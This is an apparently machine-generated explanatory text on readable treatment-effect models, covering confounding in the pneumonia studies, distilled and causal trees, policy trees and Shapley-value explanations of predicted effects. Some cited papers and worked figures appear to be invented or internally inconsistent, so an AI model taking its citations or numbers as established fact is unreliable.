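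A variable measured after treatment can hide part of the effect. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure a month later removes much of the benefit from the estimate. In the 2005 pneumonia study, the researchers excluded length of stay and hospital costs from the model's inputs because doctors would not know them when deciding where to treat a patient. A reader would spot such variables by name, but other names are misleading. In the 1997 data, the "admission" findings were the most abnormal ones from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital, so some may date from after treatment began. A reader could not tell this from a graph labelled "systolic blood pressure".

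Recorded outcomes can be just as misleading. The 1997 study counted patients as alive if they left the hospital alive or were still there after 60 days, so a patient who died at home the day after discharge counted as a survivor. Suppose an effect model uses records that miss a third of deaths among both treated and untreated patients. If the drug lowers the death rate from 23% to 17%, the records show a fall from about 15% to 11%. The predicted effect shrinks from −6 to −4 percentage points, and a person reading the model would see no sign of the error.

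The coding problem was easier to see. In the pneumonia model's graph for heart rate, risk was high for very slow and very fast hearts, but the curve looked strange in between. When Caruana and colleagues looked into this, they found that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients the value was zero, which meant the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. Similarly, patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The graph led the researchers to the problem, although a note in the 1997 paper had already explained that zero could mean normal or missing.

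### A wrong effect that looks right

A missing confounder can also leave an estimated effect with the right sign but the wrong size. Suppose the same drug's true average effect on the same 2,000 patients is −6 percentage points, but this time doctors are only slightly more likely to give it to severe cases, and the hospital does not record severity.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
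| Severe cases | 550, of whom 165 die | 450, of whom 180 die |
| Mild cases | 450, of whom 18 die | 550, of whom 33 die |
| All | 1,000, of whom 183 die (18.3%) | 1,000, of whom 213 die (21.3%) |

The model predicts an effect of −3 percentage points, half the true benefit. A doctor who reads the model expects the drug to save lives. The model predicts that it does, so the doctor has no reason to question the result, unlike the apparent harm in the first example.

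A short calculation shows how much confounding can pass unnoticed. If p is the proportion of severe cases among the 1,000 treated patients, the death rate in percent is 4 + 26p with the drug and 40 − 34p without it. The apparent effect in percentage points is the difference:

60p − 36

With p = 0.5, as in a randomized trial, this gives the true effect of −6. With p = 0.55 it gives −3. The drug appears harmful only when p exceeds 0.6. If doctors favour the mild cases instead, the drug looks better than it is, and at p = 0.4 the apparent benefit doubles to −12. A reader who knows only that the drug should help would accept any estimate from −12 to −3.

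The size of the effect can determine whether anyone gets the drug. At −3 points, doctors must treat about 33 patients to prevent one death, and at −6 points about 17. Suppose the drug has serious side effects, so a hospital uses it only if the benefit is at least 5 points. If the true effect is −6 but the hospital relies on an estimate of −3, it will stop prescribing the drug, and six more patients in every 100 will die.

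Confounding can also create a false effect modifier. Suppose the 2,000 patients are all over 70, and the hospital has another 2,000 who are younger, with the same mix of severe and mild cases. The drug works equally well in both groups, but doctors treat the younger patients without regard to severity. A readable tree that splits on age will then predict an effect of −3 points for the older patients and −6 for the younger ones. Doctors know that older people often respond less well to treatment, so this false difference seems to confirm what they already believe.

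To catch this error, a doctor would need to know that her colleagues favour severe cases among older patients, or know the size of the effect from a trial, though a trial result that precise would make the model partly redundant.

### Rejecting a true effect

Experts can also reject effects that are real. For decades, doctors avoided giving beta blockers to patients with heart failure, because the drugs weaken the heart's contractions and could make these patients worse in the short term. In 1999 two large randomized trials, CIBIS-II and MERIT-HF, each found that beta blockers reduced deaths by about a third. If a readable model had predicted this benefit from hospital records in 1985, a cardiologist would have had good reason to call it a confounding error, since doctors might have given the drugs only to the healthier patients.

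How often such rejections do harm depends on how many of a model's relations are wrong. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 relations are wrong, and an expert objects to six of those 10 and to nine of the 90 sound ones. She is a fairly good judge, but nine of her 15 objections are mistaken. If somebody edits the model every time she objects, most of the edits will make it worse.

An objection is therefore a better reason to investigate a model than to edit it. The pneumonia researchers handled most of their suspicions this way. They said they would remove or change the terms for lung disease and chest pain only if further investigation confirmed that better care explained them. Their graph for age showed small jumps in risk at about 67 and 86. They suggested that the first might reflect changes in insurance or activity after retirement, and that the second might arise because doctors treat patients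 over 85 differently, or might be an artefact. To find out, they proposed retraining the model on other samples.

They found explanations easily, which is also a reason for caution. People can find a plausible explanation for almost any jump in a graph, and an expert who has one may stop asking whether the pattern is real. Retraining the model on a new sample would expose patterns that arose by chance but not those caused by confounding, which would appear again.

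### Rudin, Lipton and Krishnan

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black box, because it would then equal the black box and nobody would need the original. The explanation may therefore mislead people about how a decision was made. A readable model avoids this problem, and its users can more easily spot a mistyped input or take account of facts that the model leaves out.

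Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. She writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized characteristics. One of her examples is a rule of a few lines, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. She concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate readable model exists.

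Equal accuracy is easier to check for predicted risks than for predicted effects, since anyone can count how many rearrests two models predicted correctly. Without a trial, the claim that a readable effect model is equally accurate depends on ignorability. Her point about faithfulness still holds, because a reader of a short tree knows exactly what it predicts, including when it predicts −3 instead of −6.

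In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton doubts that "interpretable" has a single meaning. It may mean that a person can work through the whole model by hand, that each part has its own meaning, or that people understand the training procedure. A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with thousands of heavily processed inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network. The 30-day readmission model that Caruana and his colleagues built alongside their pneumonia model had over 4,000 terms, so they presented it by showing the six most important terms for each of three patients.

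Lipton also warns against reading too much into individual weights. The relation between vaccination and the risk of flu, for instance, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that their own graphs could also change if somebody added or removed a characteristic. This is a serious problem for inspection, because the expert compares a single term with her knowledge of the world, but the term's value depends on everything else in the model. In the drug example, the predicted effect is −6 points in the model that includes severity and −3 in the equally readable model that does not.

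The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that interpretability is at best a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. She thinks people should ask in each case whether there is a better way to achieve those ends. Someone worried about biased data can study the data and the model's outputs without understanding everything in between.

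The pneumonia case partly supports her. A simple table of death rates for patients with and without each recorded illness would probably have revealed the asthma pattern, and the data's documentation explained the zeros. But the researchers had such data and noticed the asthma problem only when the rule appeared. Nobody questioned the terms for chest pain and lung disease for another 20 years, until a model displayed them. Reading the model showed people where to look, and doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma patients supplied the explanation.

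## How are readable treatment-effect models built, and how much accuracy do they lose?

An ordinary decision tree learns from examples that come with the right answer. To predict deaths from pneumonia, for instance, an algorithm tries many ways of splitting the patients and keeps the splits that best separate those who died from those who survived. The algorithm can't learn treatment effects this way, because no patient's record contains one. Some developers instead compare the treated and untreated people in each group as the tree grows. Others, including Kim and Bastani, first train a black-box model and then fit a readable model to its predictions, which is called distillation.

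### From a black box to a tree

Their method works with any kind of readable model that can predict outcomes, such as a decision tree or a list of rules. It has four steps:

1. Train a black-box model, f\*(x, t), on the records. It predicts the outcome of a person with characteristics x who gets the treatment (t = 1) or does not (t = 0).
2. Enter every person in a new data set twice, once as treated and once as untreated, and label both entries with the black box's predictions.
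3. Fit a readable model, f̂(x, t), to the new data set.
4. Subtract the readable model's two predictions for a person to get the predicted effect: τ̂(x) = f̂(x, 1) − f̂(x, 0).

The black box in their experiments was CFR-Net, a neural network that Uri Shalit and colleagues designed for observational data. It converts each person's characteristics into new variables, chosen to make treated and untreated people look as similar as possible, and predicts outcomes from those. A doctor couldn't interpret a tree built on the new variables, because its splits would be conditions such as "variable 17 above 0.3". But a tree that imitates the network's predictions can use the original characteristics.

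The second step mimics a randomized trial. Hospital records may contain few severely ill patients who didn't get a drug, but in the new data set every such patient appears once with the drug and once without it. But the extra entries are the black-box model's predictions and add no new facts about patients.

Suppose the black box correctly predicts that, with the hypothetical drug from the earlier sections, death rates are 40% without the drug and 30% with it for severe cases, and 6% and 4% for mild ones. Such a tree with a single split will split on severity, because severity changes the predicted risk by 30 percentage points on average and the drug changes it by only 6. The tree then predicts 35% for every severe case and 5% for every mild one, with or without the drug, so all its predicted effects are zero. It needs a second level of splits, on treatment, to produce the correct effects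 of −10 and −2 percentage points. A tree of this kind therefore uses up splits on prognostic factors before it can show any effects. To find the effect for a patient, the reader also has to follow the tree twice, once with the treatment and once without, and subtract.

### The error bound

Kim and Bastani measure accuracy by the average squared error of the predicted effects, the score described earlier that requires knowing the true effects. Researchers call it the precision in estimation of heterogeneous effect (PEHE, or ε_PEHE in formulas). Lower values are better, despite the word "precision". The square root is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the outcome. For the hypothetical drug, a model that predicts −6 points for everybody has a root PEHE of 4 points, even though it gets the average effect right. A model that predicts no effect for anybody has a root PEHE of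 7.2 points.

Their Theorem 3.3 sets an upper limit on the PEHE of the readable model. In simplified notation, it is

ε_PEHE ≤ 8D + 4(L₁ + L₀ + B·M − 2σ²)

- **D** is the average squared difference between the readable model's predictions and the black box's, when everybody counts once as treated and once as untreated. It measures how badly the readable model imitates the black box.
- **L₁ and L₀** are the black box's average squared errors on the observed outcomes of treated and untreated people.
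- **B·M** covers the predictions that nobody can check, such as how the treated people would have fared without treatment. M measures how different the two groups still look after the network has converted their characteristics, and B is a scaling constant. If the groups look alike, accuracy in one should carry over to the other.
- **σ²** reflects random variation in outcomes that no model could predict. The formula subtracts it because it inflates L₁ and L₀ without making the predicted effects any worse.

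The factors of 8 and 4 allow for the worst case, in which all the errors shift a predicted effect in the same direction. The real error can be much smaller than the limit.

The theorem assumes ignorability, and if that fails, the error can also be much larger than the limit. Suppose a hospital recorded nothing about its 2,000 patients except who got the drug and who died. The black box would predict a death rate of 24.8% with the drug and 12.8% without it. A tiny tree could copy these predictions perfectly, so D would be zero. The treated and untreated patients would look identical in the records, so M would also be zero, and the errors in L₁ and L₀ would look like random variation. An analyst would therefore estimate the limit at about zero. But the model would predict that the drug raises the death rate by 12 points when it actually lowers it by 6, an error of 18 points.

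Kim and Bastani say the most important task for future work is to avoid this assumption. They suggest using instrumental variables, which influence who gets a treatment but affect the outcome only through the treatment.

### How much accuracy the trees lost

Kim and Bastani's main experiment used data on 747 children from the Infant Health and Development Program, an American programme for premature babies. The 25 characteristics of the children and their mothers are real, but the outcomes come from 1,000 simulations, so the true effects are known. The table gives the average root PEHE for some of their models.

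| Model | Trained to imitate the black box | Trained directly on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (CFR-Net) | – | 0.926 |
| Tree with up to 3 levels of splits | 4.462 | 4.930 |
| Tree with up to 6 levels | 3.668 | 4.305 |
| Honest tree with up to 6 levels | 3.694 | 4.086 |
| Linear model (LASSO) | 5.725 | 5.777 |
| Gradient-boosted trees (not readable) | 1.845 | 2.799 |

Distillation improved every model, but the trees remained far less accurate than the black box. For the ordinary six-level tree, distillation closed only about a fifth of the gap and left an error of 3.668, about four times the black box's 0.926. The tree's estimates must therefore differ from the black box's by at least 2.7, which means most of the tree's error must come from imitating the black box poorly. Even a perfect black box would improve this tree only a little.

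Making the tree easier to read made it less accurate. A three-level tree has at most eight leaves (the groups at the ends of its branches), compared with 64 for a six-level tree. The distilled three-level tree was less accurate than the six-level tree built without the black box. The linear model was the least accurate, perhaps because a model that only adds up the characteristics and the treatment predicts the same effect for everybody.

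How serious these errors are depends on the size of the true effects. *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints* (Acharva and Yener, 2026) uses ten simulated outcome sets from the same programme. Its figures imply that the treatment raised the outcome by about 4.6 on average, so a typical error of 3.7 is nearly as large as the effect. But the scale of the outcomes varies widely between simulations, and a few sets with very large effects can dominate an average.

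The results were different on data about a job-training programme, which covered 722 people from a randomized trial and 2,490 untreated people from an observational study. The outcomes were real and the true effects unknown, so Kim and Bastani calculated the policy risk, which is the estimated share of people who would be out of work if everyone with a positive predicted effect got the training and nobody else did. The black box had a policy risk of 0.235. An honest tree with up to five levels had a lower risk, 0.216, when trained directly on the data, but the same risk as the black box when trained to imitate it.

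With standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02, these differences could easily be due to chance. The readable model lost no accuracy here, and distillation didn't help. The black box seems to have learned a simple rule, since none of the trees that imitated it grew beyond three levels.

A doctor who reads a distilled tree sees the exact rule behind the tree's predictions, but she can't see how far they depart from the black box's predictions or from the truth. If an effect looks wrong to her, the cause may be confounding in the records, a mistake by the black box or a detail that the tree was too small to copy. An analyst can detect a copying error by comparing the two models' predictions for the same patient. The doctor's approval of the tree gives no assurance about the black box, so a hospital that wants the benefit of her review has to use the tree and accept its larger errors. Kim and Bastani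 tested the accuracy of their trees but did not ask any doctors, judges or caseworkers to read them, so their study doesn't show whether reading a tree helps people find mistakes.

### Causal trees

The honest trees in the table are a type of causal tree, which the economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens introduced in 2016. A causal tree needs no black box. It estimates the effect in a group as the average outcome of the treated people minus the average outcome of the untreated people. At each step, a common version of the algorithm tries every possible split into a left group and a right group and chooses the one with the highest value of

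n_L · n_R / (n_L + n_R) × (τ̂_L − τ̂_R)²

Here n_L and n_R are the sizes of the two groups, and τ̂_L and τ̂_R are their estimated effects. The formula favours splits between large groups with very different effects. The tree is easier to use than one that predicts outcomes, because each leaf describes a group and gives its effect directly.

Choosing the largest difference also tends to exaggerate it. If a drug works equally well for everybody, one of several hundred possible splits will still show a big difference by chance, and the algorithm will choose it. An honest tree uses one half of the data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects, so that chance differences mostly disappear. But each estimate then uses half as many people, which raises its standard error by about 40%.

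Whether honesty is worthwhile depends on the data. Among the six-level trees that Kim and Bastani trained directly, the honest tree was more accurate than the ordinary one. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) reports that less cautious methods can do better when effects are highly nonlinear and depend on many combinations of characteristics. It also cites theoretical work on causal trees, which found that honesty does not fix the errors caused by very small leaves. An effect estimated from a leaf with three treated and three untreated people is unreliable, whichever half of the data they come from.

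Confounding causes a separate problem. *Splitting the Difference* (Ihlo and Behr, 2026) illustrates it with six imaginary people for whom a treatment does nothing. People with better prospects are more likely to get the treatment, so simply comparing treated and untreated people suggests a benefit of ⅓. Splitting on the confounder would give the correct effect of zero on both sides, but the usual formula for choosing splits doesn't reward this, because the two effects are equal. A different split scores higher, with an estimated effect of ½ on one side and zero on the other, so the treatment would appear to help one group.

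The algorithm solves this by giving each split a second score, for how much it changes the average estimated effect. For example, in the records of the 2,000 patients, the drug seems to raise the death rate by 12 percentage points. Splitting these patients by severity gives effects of −10 and −2, which average −6. The average has moved by 18 points, so the split scores 18² = 324 for correcting bias, but only ¼ × 8² = 16 for finding different effects. The algorithm chooses the split with the highest score of either kind and labels it accordingly, here as a correction for bias.

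These labels let readers check the confounders against what they know, which an ordinary causal tree does not. A docter who knows that her colleagues give the drug mostly to severe cases would expect severity to appear as a confounder, and she could object if it didn't. But the label shows only the larger of the two scores, and severity also modifies the effect in percentage points, so it might not be labeled a confounder even if it is one. The method also assumes that the data contain every confounder.

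Ihlo and Behr combine many of these trees into an "interpretable causal forest". The whole forest is too large to read, so the method gives each characteristic two importance scores, one for bias and one for differences in effect. In an analysis of 1,566 smokers, age was the most important confounder, and starting weight was the most important influence on how much quitting changed their weight.

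On the infant-health benchmark, the forest's average error was 2.99, compared with 3.72 for the standard causal forest. On a second benchmark, its error was 1.57, lower than the standard forest's 2.19 but higher than the 1.32 of a more complicated kind of forest. CausalPFN, a black-box method, was more accurate than any of these forests in most settings.

### Distilling the effects themselves

A distilled tree can also learn effects instead of outcomes. In *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, Huang, Tang and Kenney (2025) use a black-box model (the "teacher") to predict each person's treatment effect, then train a decision tree (the "student") on those predictions. For the hypothetical drug, a single split on severity would be enough to give the effects of −10 and −2, because the tree no longer has to predict who will die.

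They use the student only to define the groups. To estimate the effect in each group, they compare the outcomes of treated and untreated people whose data were not used to train either model. If the teacher overestimates an effect, the error can affect how people are grouped but not the effect reported for each group. In a randomized trial, such as the HIV drug trial they analysed, the reported effect is also free of confounding.

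The teacher can use more characteristics than the student. Acharva and Yener describe an earlier method by Maggie Makar and colleagues in which the teacher adjusts for a broad set of possible confounders, while the student uses only the few characteristics needed to predict the effect. The resulting rule is shorter but harder to check. If a tree splits only on age, a doctor can't tell whether the teacher adjusted for severity or the hospital never recorded it, so she also needs a list of the teacher's inputs.

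Acharva and Yener tested several teachers and students on the ten infant-health outcome sets. Each model chose up to 70% of the children for treatment. The last column below compares the resulting gain with that of a perfect choice, using the average outcomes that Acharva and Yener report.

| Model | Root PEHE | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian causal forest (teacher) | 1.84 | 99% |
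| Decision tree trained on the teacher's effects | 3.22 | 92% |
| Causal tree trained directly | 4.46 | 75% |
| Choosing 70% of the children at random | – | 66% |

The distilled tree's errors were 75% larger than its teacher's, but it lost only a small part of the gain. To choose the right children, a model only has to rank them in roughly the right order, even if it gets the sizes of the effects wrong, but a doctor who tells a patient how much a drug will help needs the size. The comparison also somewhat favors distillation, because the distilled tree could have up to eight leaves and the causal tree only three.

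One of their analyses of real health data covers diabetes among Pima women, where the "intervention" was a change from being obese to not being obese. According to one leaf, the change would lower the probability of diabetes by 44.9 percentage points for women with at most three pregnancies and a family-history score above 0.738. This rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify how the women would lose the weight, and surgery and a diet could have very different effects. The model also adjusted only for age, number of pregnancies and the family-history score, so a doctor might well suspect confounding by diet or exercise.

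### Rules, actions and local models

A tree puts each person in exactly one group, but other readable models let the groups overlap. In 2020 Falco Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues introduced the Causal Rule Ensemble, which extracts many short rules from trees fitted to estimated effects, discards most of them and estimates the contribution of the rest on separate data. The predicted effect is a sum:

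τ̂(x) = a₀ + a₁r₁(x) + a₂r₂(x) + …

Each r equals 1 if the person fits the rule and 0 if not. For example, a model might have a basic effect of −2 points, a further −8 for severe cases and +3 for patients with kidney disease, which gives −7 for a severe case with kidney disease. Each term is easy to compare with medical knowledge, but its value depends on the other terms. In the developers' simulations, the method's accuracy was competitive with existing methods.

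Causal Rule Learning, a later method, takes rules from a causal forest and weights them to combine the effects of all the groups a person belongs to. In its developers' tests, it did best when the true effects were complex and the sample was large enough.

Policy trees leave out the effects and recommend an action in each leaf. To build one, an analyst first gives each person a score that estimates the benefit of treatment:

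Γ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + T(Y − μ̂₁(X)) / ê(X) − (1 − T)(Y − μ̂₀(X)) / (1 − ê(X))

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and ê is the estimated propensity score. The last two terms use the person's actual outcome to correct the predictions. The score is called doubly robust because its average is right if either the predicted outcomes or the propensity scores are right, as long as ignorability holds. An algorithm then looks for the small tree that assigns treatment to the group with the highest total score. If the tree has only two or three levels, the algorithm can search all possible trees instead of choosing one split at a time.

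Developers of policy trees usually measure accuracy by regret, which is the benefit lost compared with the best possible tree of the same size. Low regret therefore shows that a small tree is close to the best small tree, but not that it is good enough.

A policy tree is the quickest of these models to read, but it gives an expert the least to check. In the earlier example, confounding shrank the estimated benefit from 6 points to 3, below the hospital's threshold. A policy tree would show only "do not treat", without the 3-point estimate that a trial result might have led the expert to question.

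*Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (Khadem Charvadeh, Panageas and Chen, 2026) argues that a single rule for all patients may be too crude. It cites a study of the breast cancer drug tamoxifen in which patients who processed the drug unusually slowly or unusually fast had a higher risk of dying of the disease. A rule that assumes risk steadily rises or falls with processing speed would miss this pattern.

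Their method starts with a black-box model and one patient. It generates artificial patients who resemble her, randomly assigns each to treatment or no treatment, and records the black-box model's predictions. It then fits several simple linear models to these predictions and uses another network to decide how much weight each linear model gets for a given patient. The doctor sees which characteristics raise or lower the benefit of treatment for patients like this one. The researchers report that, in simulations, the method accurately recovered the true local weights and the best treatments.

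Such a rule can help with an individual decision, but nobody can review the rules for all future patients before a hospital approves the system. The rule also describes a black box's behaviour near one patient, so it is closer to a post hoc explanation than to a readable model.

### Is the loss inevitable?

How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on how closely its form matches the pattern of true effects. Suppose a drug's benefit rises steadily from 0 points at age 40 to 10 points at age 80, and patients are spread evenly over those ages. A straight line fits this pattern perfectly, while a tree with two equal age groups has a root PEHE of 1.4 points and one with eight has 0.36. If the benefit instead jumps from 0 to 10 points at age 60, a tree with one split fits perfectly, and the best straight line has a root PEHE of 2.5 points.

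Trees work poorly when effects change gradually with several characteristics at once. A tree that splits each of three characteristics into eight groups has 512 leaves, which is too many for anyone to read, and most data sets don't have enough observations for each leaf. A black-box model can combine information from all these groups, which may explain its large advantage in the infant-health simulations.

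Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, takes up Rudin's argument that readable models can match black boxes on tabular data. He combines a diagram of which variables cause which others with a curve or short equation for each link. To predict the effect of changing one variable, the model follows the change through the diagram. He reports that these models were competitive in both what-if analyses and ordinary prediction. Experts can also examine and dispute the causal assumptions, because each arrow in the diagram, and each missing arrow, represents one.

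Results on real data also suggest that simple models can perform about as well as complex ones. In Acharva and Yener's three analyses of diabetes and sleep problems, every distilled model came within about one percentage point of the model it was distilled from in the estimated share of people who would avoid the bad outcome. In the sleep study, groups formed without any information about outcomes produced the highest estimate among the models that had to keep to a budget.

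But these ties are weak evidence. In the obesity analysis, the 95% confidence interval for one distilled tree ran from 72% to 85%, wide enough that a considerable loss could go undetected. With real data, an analyst can measure precisely how far a tree departs from its teacher, but not how far either is from the true effects. Simulated effects are known, but they may not resemble those of real patients.

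### Would another sample give the same tree?

Decision trees are unstable. When an algorithm chooses one split at a time, age and kidney function may be almost equally good choices for the first. Replacing a few patients in the data can change which one it chooses, and every later split then changes too. The original and new trees may make similar predictions, but a reader could draw different conclusions from them about whom a drug helps.

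Trees that predict effects are especially prone to this, because differences in effect are harder to detect than differences in risk. In a trial of the hypothetical drug with 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild cases, the death rate would be about 30 points higher in severe cases, with a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a risk model would split on severity in almost any sample. The drug's effects in the two groups differ by only 8 points, with a standard error of 3.3. An honest tree would use only half the patients to choose its splits, which raises the standard error to 4.7. In many samples, some irrelevant characteristic would show a larger difference in effect by chance.

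Huang and colleagues argue that distillation makes the splits more stable because the teacher smooths out much of the noise before the student is fitted. They prove that, under certain conditions, their method finds the right groups as the sample grows. One condition is that a single best split exists, which is not the case if the drug works equally well for everybody. They also propose an index of how similar the groups remain across fitted trees, which analysts can use to choose the teacher that gives the most stable groups. They report that their method produced more stable groups than existing methods on the HIV trial.

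Changing the teacher can also change the tree's rules. When Acharva and Yener used a different teacher for the obesity analysis, a comparable high-benefit group consisted of women with one to five pregnancies and a family-history score between 0.589 and 1.280. Its predicted benefit was 33.1 points, compared with 44.9 for the group found with the original teacher. Both trees linked a high family-history score with a large benefit, and the researchers gave such recurring patterns more weight than exact cut-offs. In their glucose analysis, however, even the role of the family-history score depended on the teacher.

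Small differences between models matter most to people near a cut-off. In three of the four teacher–student pairs in the obesity analysis, the two models' overall rankings agreed well, but their rankings of women close to the budget limit were unrelated or slightly opposed. A woman near the limit might be selected for help by one model and not by the other.

An expert who sees only one tree can't tell which splits would appear again in a new sample. The analyst could refit the tree on, say, 100 random resamples of the data and show beside each split how often it reappeared. If a split on age appears in 95 of the trees, the expert has good reason to ask how doctors treat older patients, but if it appears in only 20, the split may be due to chance.

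## Do explanations of a black-box model show what drives its predicted effects?

A hospital that finds a readable tree too inaccurate can keep the black box and attach a post hoc explanation to each prediction. The explanation usually lists the patient's characteristics and how much each one raised or lowered the predicted effect. A doctor might take this list to show which characteristics the model uses, which ones change the drug's effect in real patients, or that the predicted effect is right. Because these are different claims, a list that describes the model perfectly can still mislead her about the drug.

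### Sharing out a predicted effect

Many of these lists use Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a payout fairly among players who cooperate. Here the players are the patient's characteristics, and the payout is the gap between her prediction and the average one. The share of characteristic j, out of p characteristics, is

φⱼ = Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] / (p · C(p − 1, |S|))

The sum runs over every set S of the other characteristics, v(S) is the prediction for someone about whom only S is known, and C(p − 1, |S|) is the number of sets the same size as S. The result is the average change in the prediction when j is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the patient's characteristics one at a time. The shares always add up to the whole gap.

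To explain an effect instead of an outcome, one changes only v. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2025), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, use the average effect among people who share the characteristics in S:

v(S) = E[τ(X) | X_S = x_S]

A model could use severity alone to correctly predict the effects of the hypothetical drug from the earlier sections. For a patient about whom nothing is known, it would predict the average effect, −6 percentage points. For a severe case it would predict −10, so an explanation would attribute the difference of −4 to severity. For a mild case it would predict −2, and the explanation would attribute +4 to severity.

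Explaining the two predicted outcomes separately gives very different numbers from explaining the predicted effect. Without the drug, a severe case has a 40% risk of death and the average is 23%, so severity's share is +17 points. With the drug, a severe case has a 30% risk and the average is 17%, so its share is +13. The difference between these shares, −4, is severity's share of the drug's effect. If the drug lowered everybody's risk by 6 points, severity would still dominate both explanations of risk, but its share of the effect would be zero.

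### When two characteristics go together

Suppose the hospital has an acute ward and a general ward with 1,000 patients each. The acute ward holds 800 of the severe cases and 200 of the mild ones. The ward does not affect how the drug works.

If nobody recorded severity, even a model trained on a large randomized trial can only predict the average effect on each ward, which is −8.4 points on the acute ward and −3.6 on the general ward. The explanation for an acute patient attributes −2.4 points of the predicted effect to the ward. This describes the model correctly, but a doctor who read it as a fact about the drug might think that moving a patient to the acute ward would make the drug work better.

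Recording severity doesn't entirely remove the problem. The table shows three ways of scoring both characteristics for a severe case on the acute ward. "Keep one in" is how far the predicted effect moves when a characteristic is added first, and "leave one out" is how far it moves when that characteristic is added last.

| | Keep one in | Leave one out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | −4.0 | −1.6 | −2.8 |
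| Ward | −2.4 | 0 | −1.2 |

The ward's Shapley value is still −1.2, because knowing the ward gives information about severity whenever severity comes later in the order. Leaving out one characteristic at a time avoids this mistake, but as Morzywołek and colleagues point out, two perfectly correlated characteristics then both score zero, even when they predict the effect very well.

Some software computes v differently, filling in the unknown characteristics with values from randomly chosen patients, regardless of the known ones. The ward then gets zero and severity gets the full −4, because the model ignores the ward once it has severity. This version shows which characteristics the model uses, while the version in the table shows which ones carry information about the effect. Filling in values at random can also produce combinations that no real patient has, such as a newborn with a history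 of smoking. A doctor who sees only "ward: −1.2" can't tell which version produced it.

The same ambiguity arose in a COVID-19 vaccine trial. Morzywołek and colleagues analysed 597 participants who had previously been infected, and asked which characteristics changed the vaccine's effect on antibodies against an Omicron strain. They found evidence for two, starting antibody level and country, on both the keep-one-in and Shapley measures. People who started with few antibodies gained more, which makes biological sense because the body limits how many it produces. Country is harder to interpret. The estimated effect was lowest in Japan, Kenya and Mexico, where people on placebo had notably more of these antibodies. The researchers suggest that more people there may already have caught Omicron, in which case country would be a proxy for past Omicron infection, much like the ward in the earlier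 example.

A different family of methods, do-Shapley values, tries to give credit only to causes. It replaces v(S) with the expected outcome if someone intervened to set the characteristics in S to the patient's values. Moving patients between wards would not change the outcome, so the ward would get no credit. But this calculation needs a diagram of which variables cause which others, and *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that the diagram is known. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) reduces the computation required and proves that, without further assumptions, the data and diagram determine all the shares if and only if they determine the effect of intervening on each variable alone. An analyst can check this condition before training any model. The diagram still has to come from people who know the field, and the method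 explains an outcome, not a difference between two outcomes.

### Accurate explanations of wrong effects

So far the predicted effects have been correct. Suppose instead that the model learns from ordinary records, which again omit severity, and that doctors on both wards give the drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. On the acute ward, 28.5% of treated patients and 23.0% of untreated patients die. On the general ward, the rates are 17.0% and 8.0%. The model predicts that the drug raises the death rate by 5.5 percentage points on the acute ward and 9.0 on the general ward.

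A Shapley explanation would correctly show that being on the acute ward reduces the predicted harm by about 1.8 points. Its shares would add up exactly to the prediction, even though the prediction would have the wrong sign.

Explanations of effects can also leave out a confounder that the analyst did record. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, show that if a confounder shifts the outcomes of treated and untreated people by similar amounts, the shifts cancel in the CATE and the confounder disappears from the explanation. A doctor who doesn't see severity in the explanation could therefore be wrong to object that the model ignored it. The model may have adjusted for severity properly and estimated that it doesn't change the effect.

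Their own method applies Shapley values to the bias instead of the effect. For each set of characteristics, it measures

b_S = (observed difference between treated and untreated people, given S) − (average effect, given S)

and shares out the total bias among the characteristics that remove it. In the records of the 2,000 patients, the observed difference is +12 points and the true effect is −6, so the bias is 18 points. If severity is the only recorded characteristic, it gets all 18. A doctor who knows how her colleagues prescribe could compare that with her experience, which she can't do with an ordinary explanation of effects.

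The calculation works only if the effect it subtracts is correct, and that effect comes from a model that adjusts for every recorded characteristic. If the records include the ward but not severity, the adjusted effect is about +7.2 points. The method would then report 4.8 points of confounding, all attributed to the ward, when the real figure is 18 points. It can show which recorded characteristics cause bias, but not whether the final estimate is free of bias.

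### Do effect models find the effect modifiers?

Even without hidden confounders, a model may rely on the wrong characteristics. In *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022) tested this by simulating treatments and outcomes, so they knew which characteristics drove the effects. The characteristics themselves came from real people or objects in four data sets, with between 39 and 100 characteristics each. In each simulation, about a fifth of the characteristics were purely prognostic. Another two fifths were effect modifiers, with one fifth affecting only the treated outcome and the other only the untreated outcome. The rest affected neither outcome.

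They could not use the infant-health benchmark that Kim and Bastani had used to test their trees. In that benchmark, every relevant characteristic is both a prognostic factor and an effect modifier, so a model can't confuse the two.

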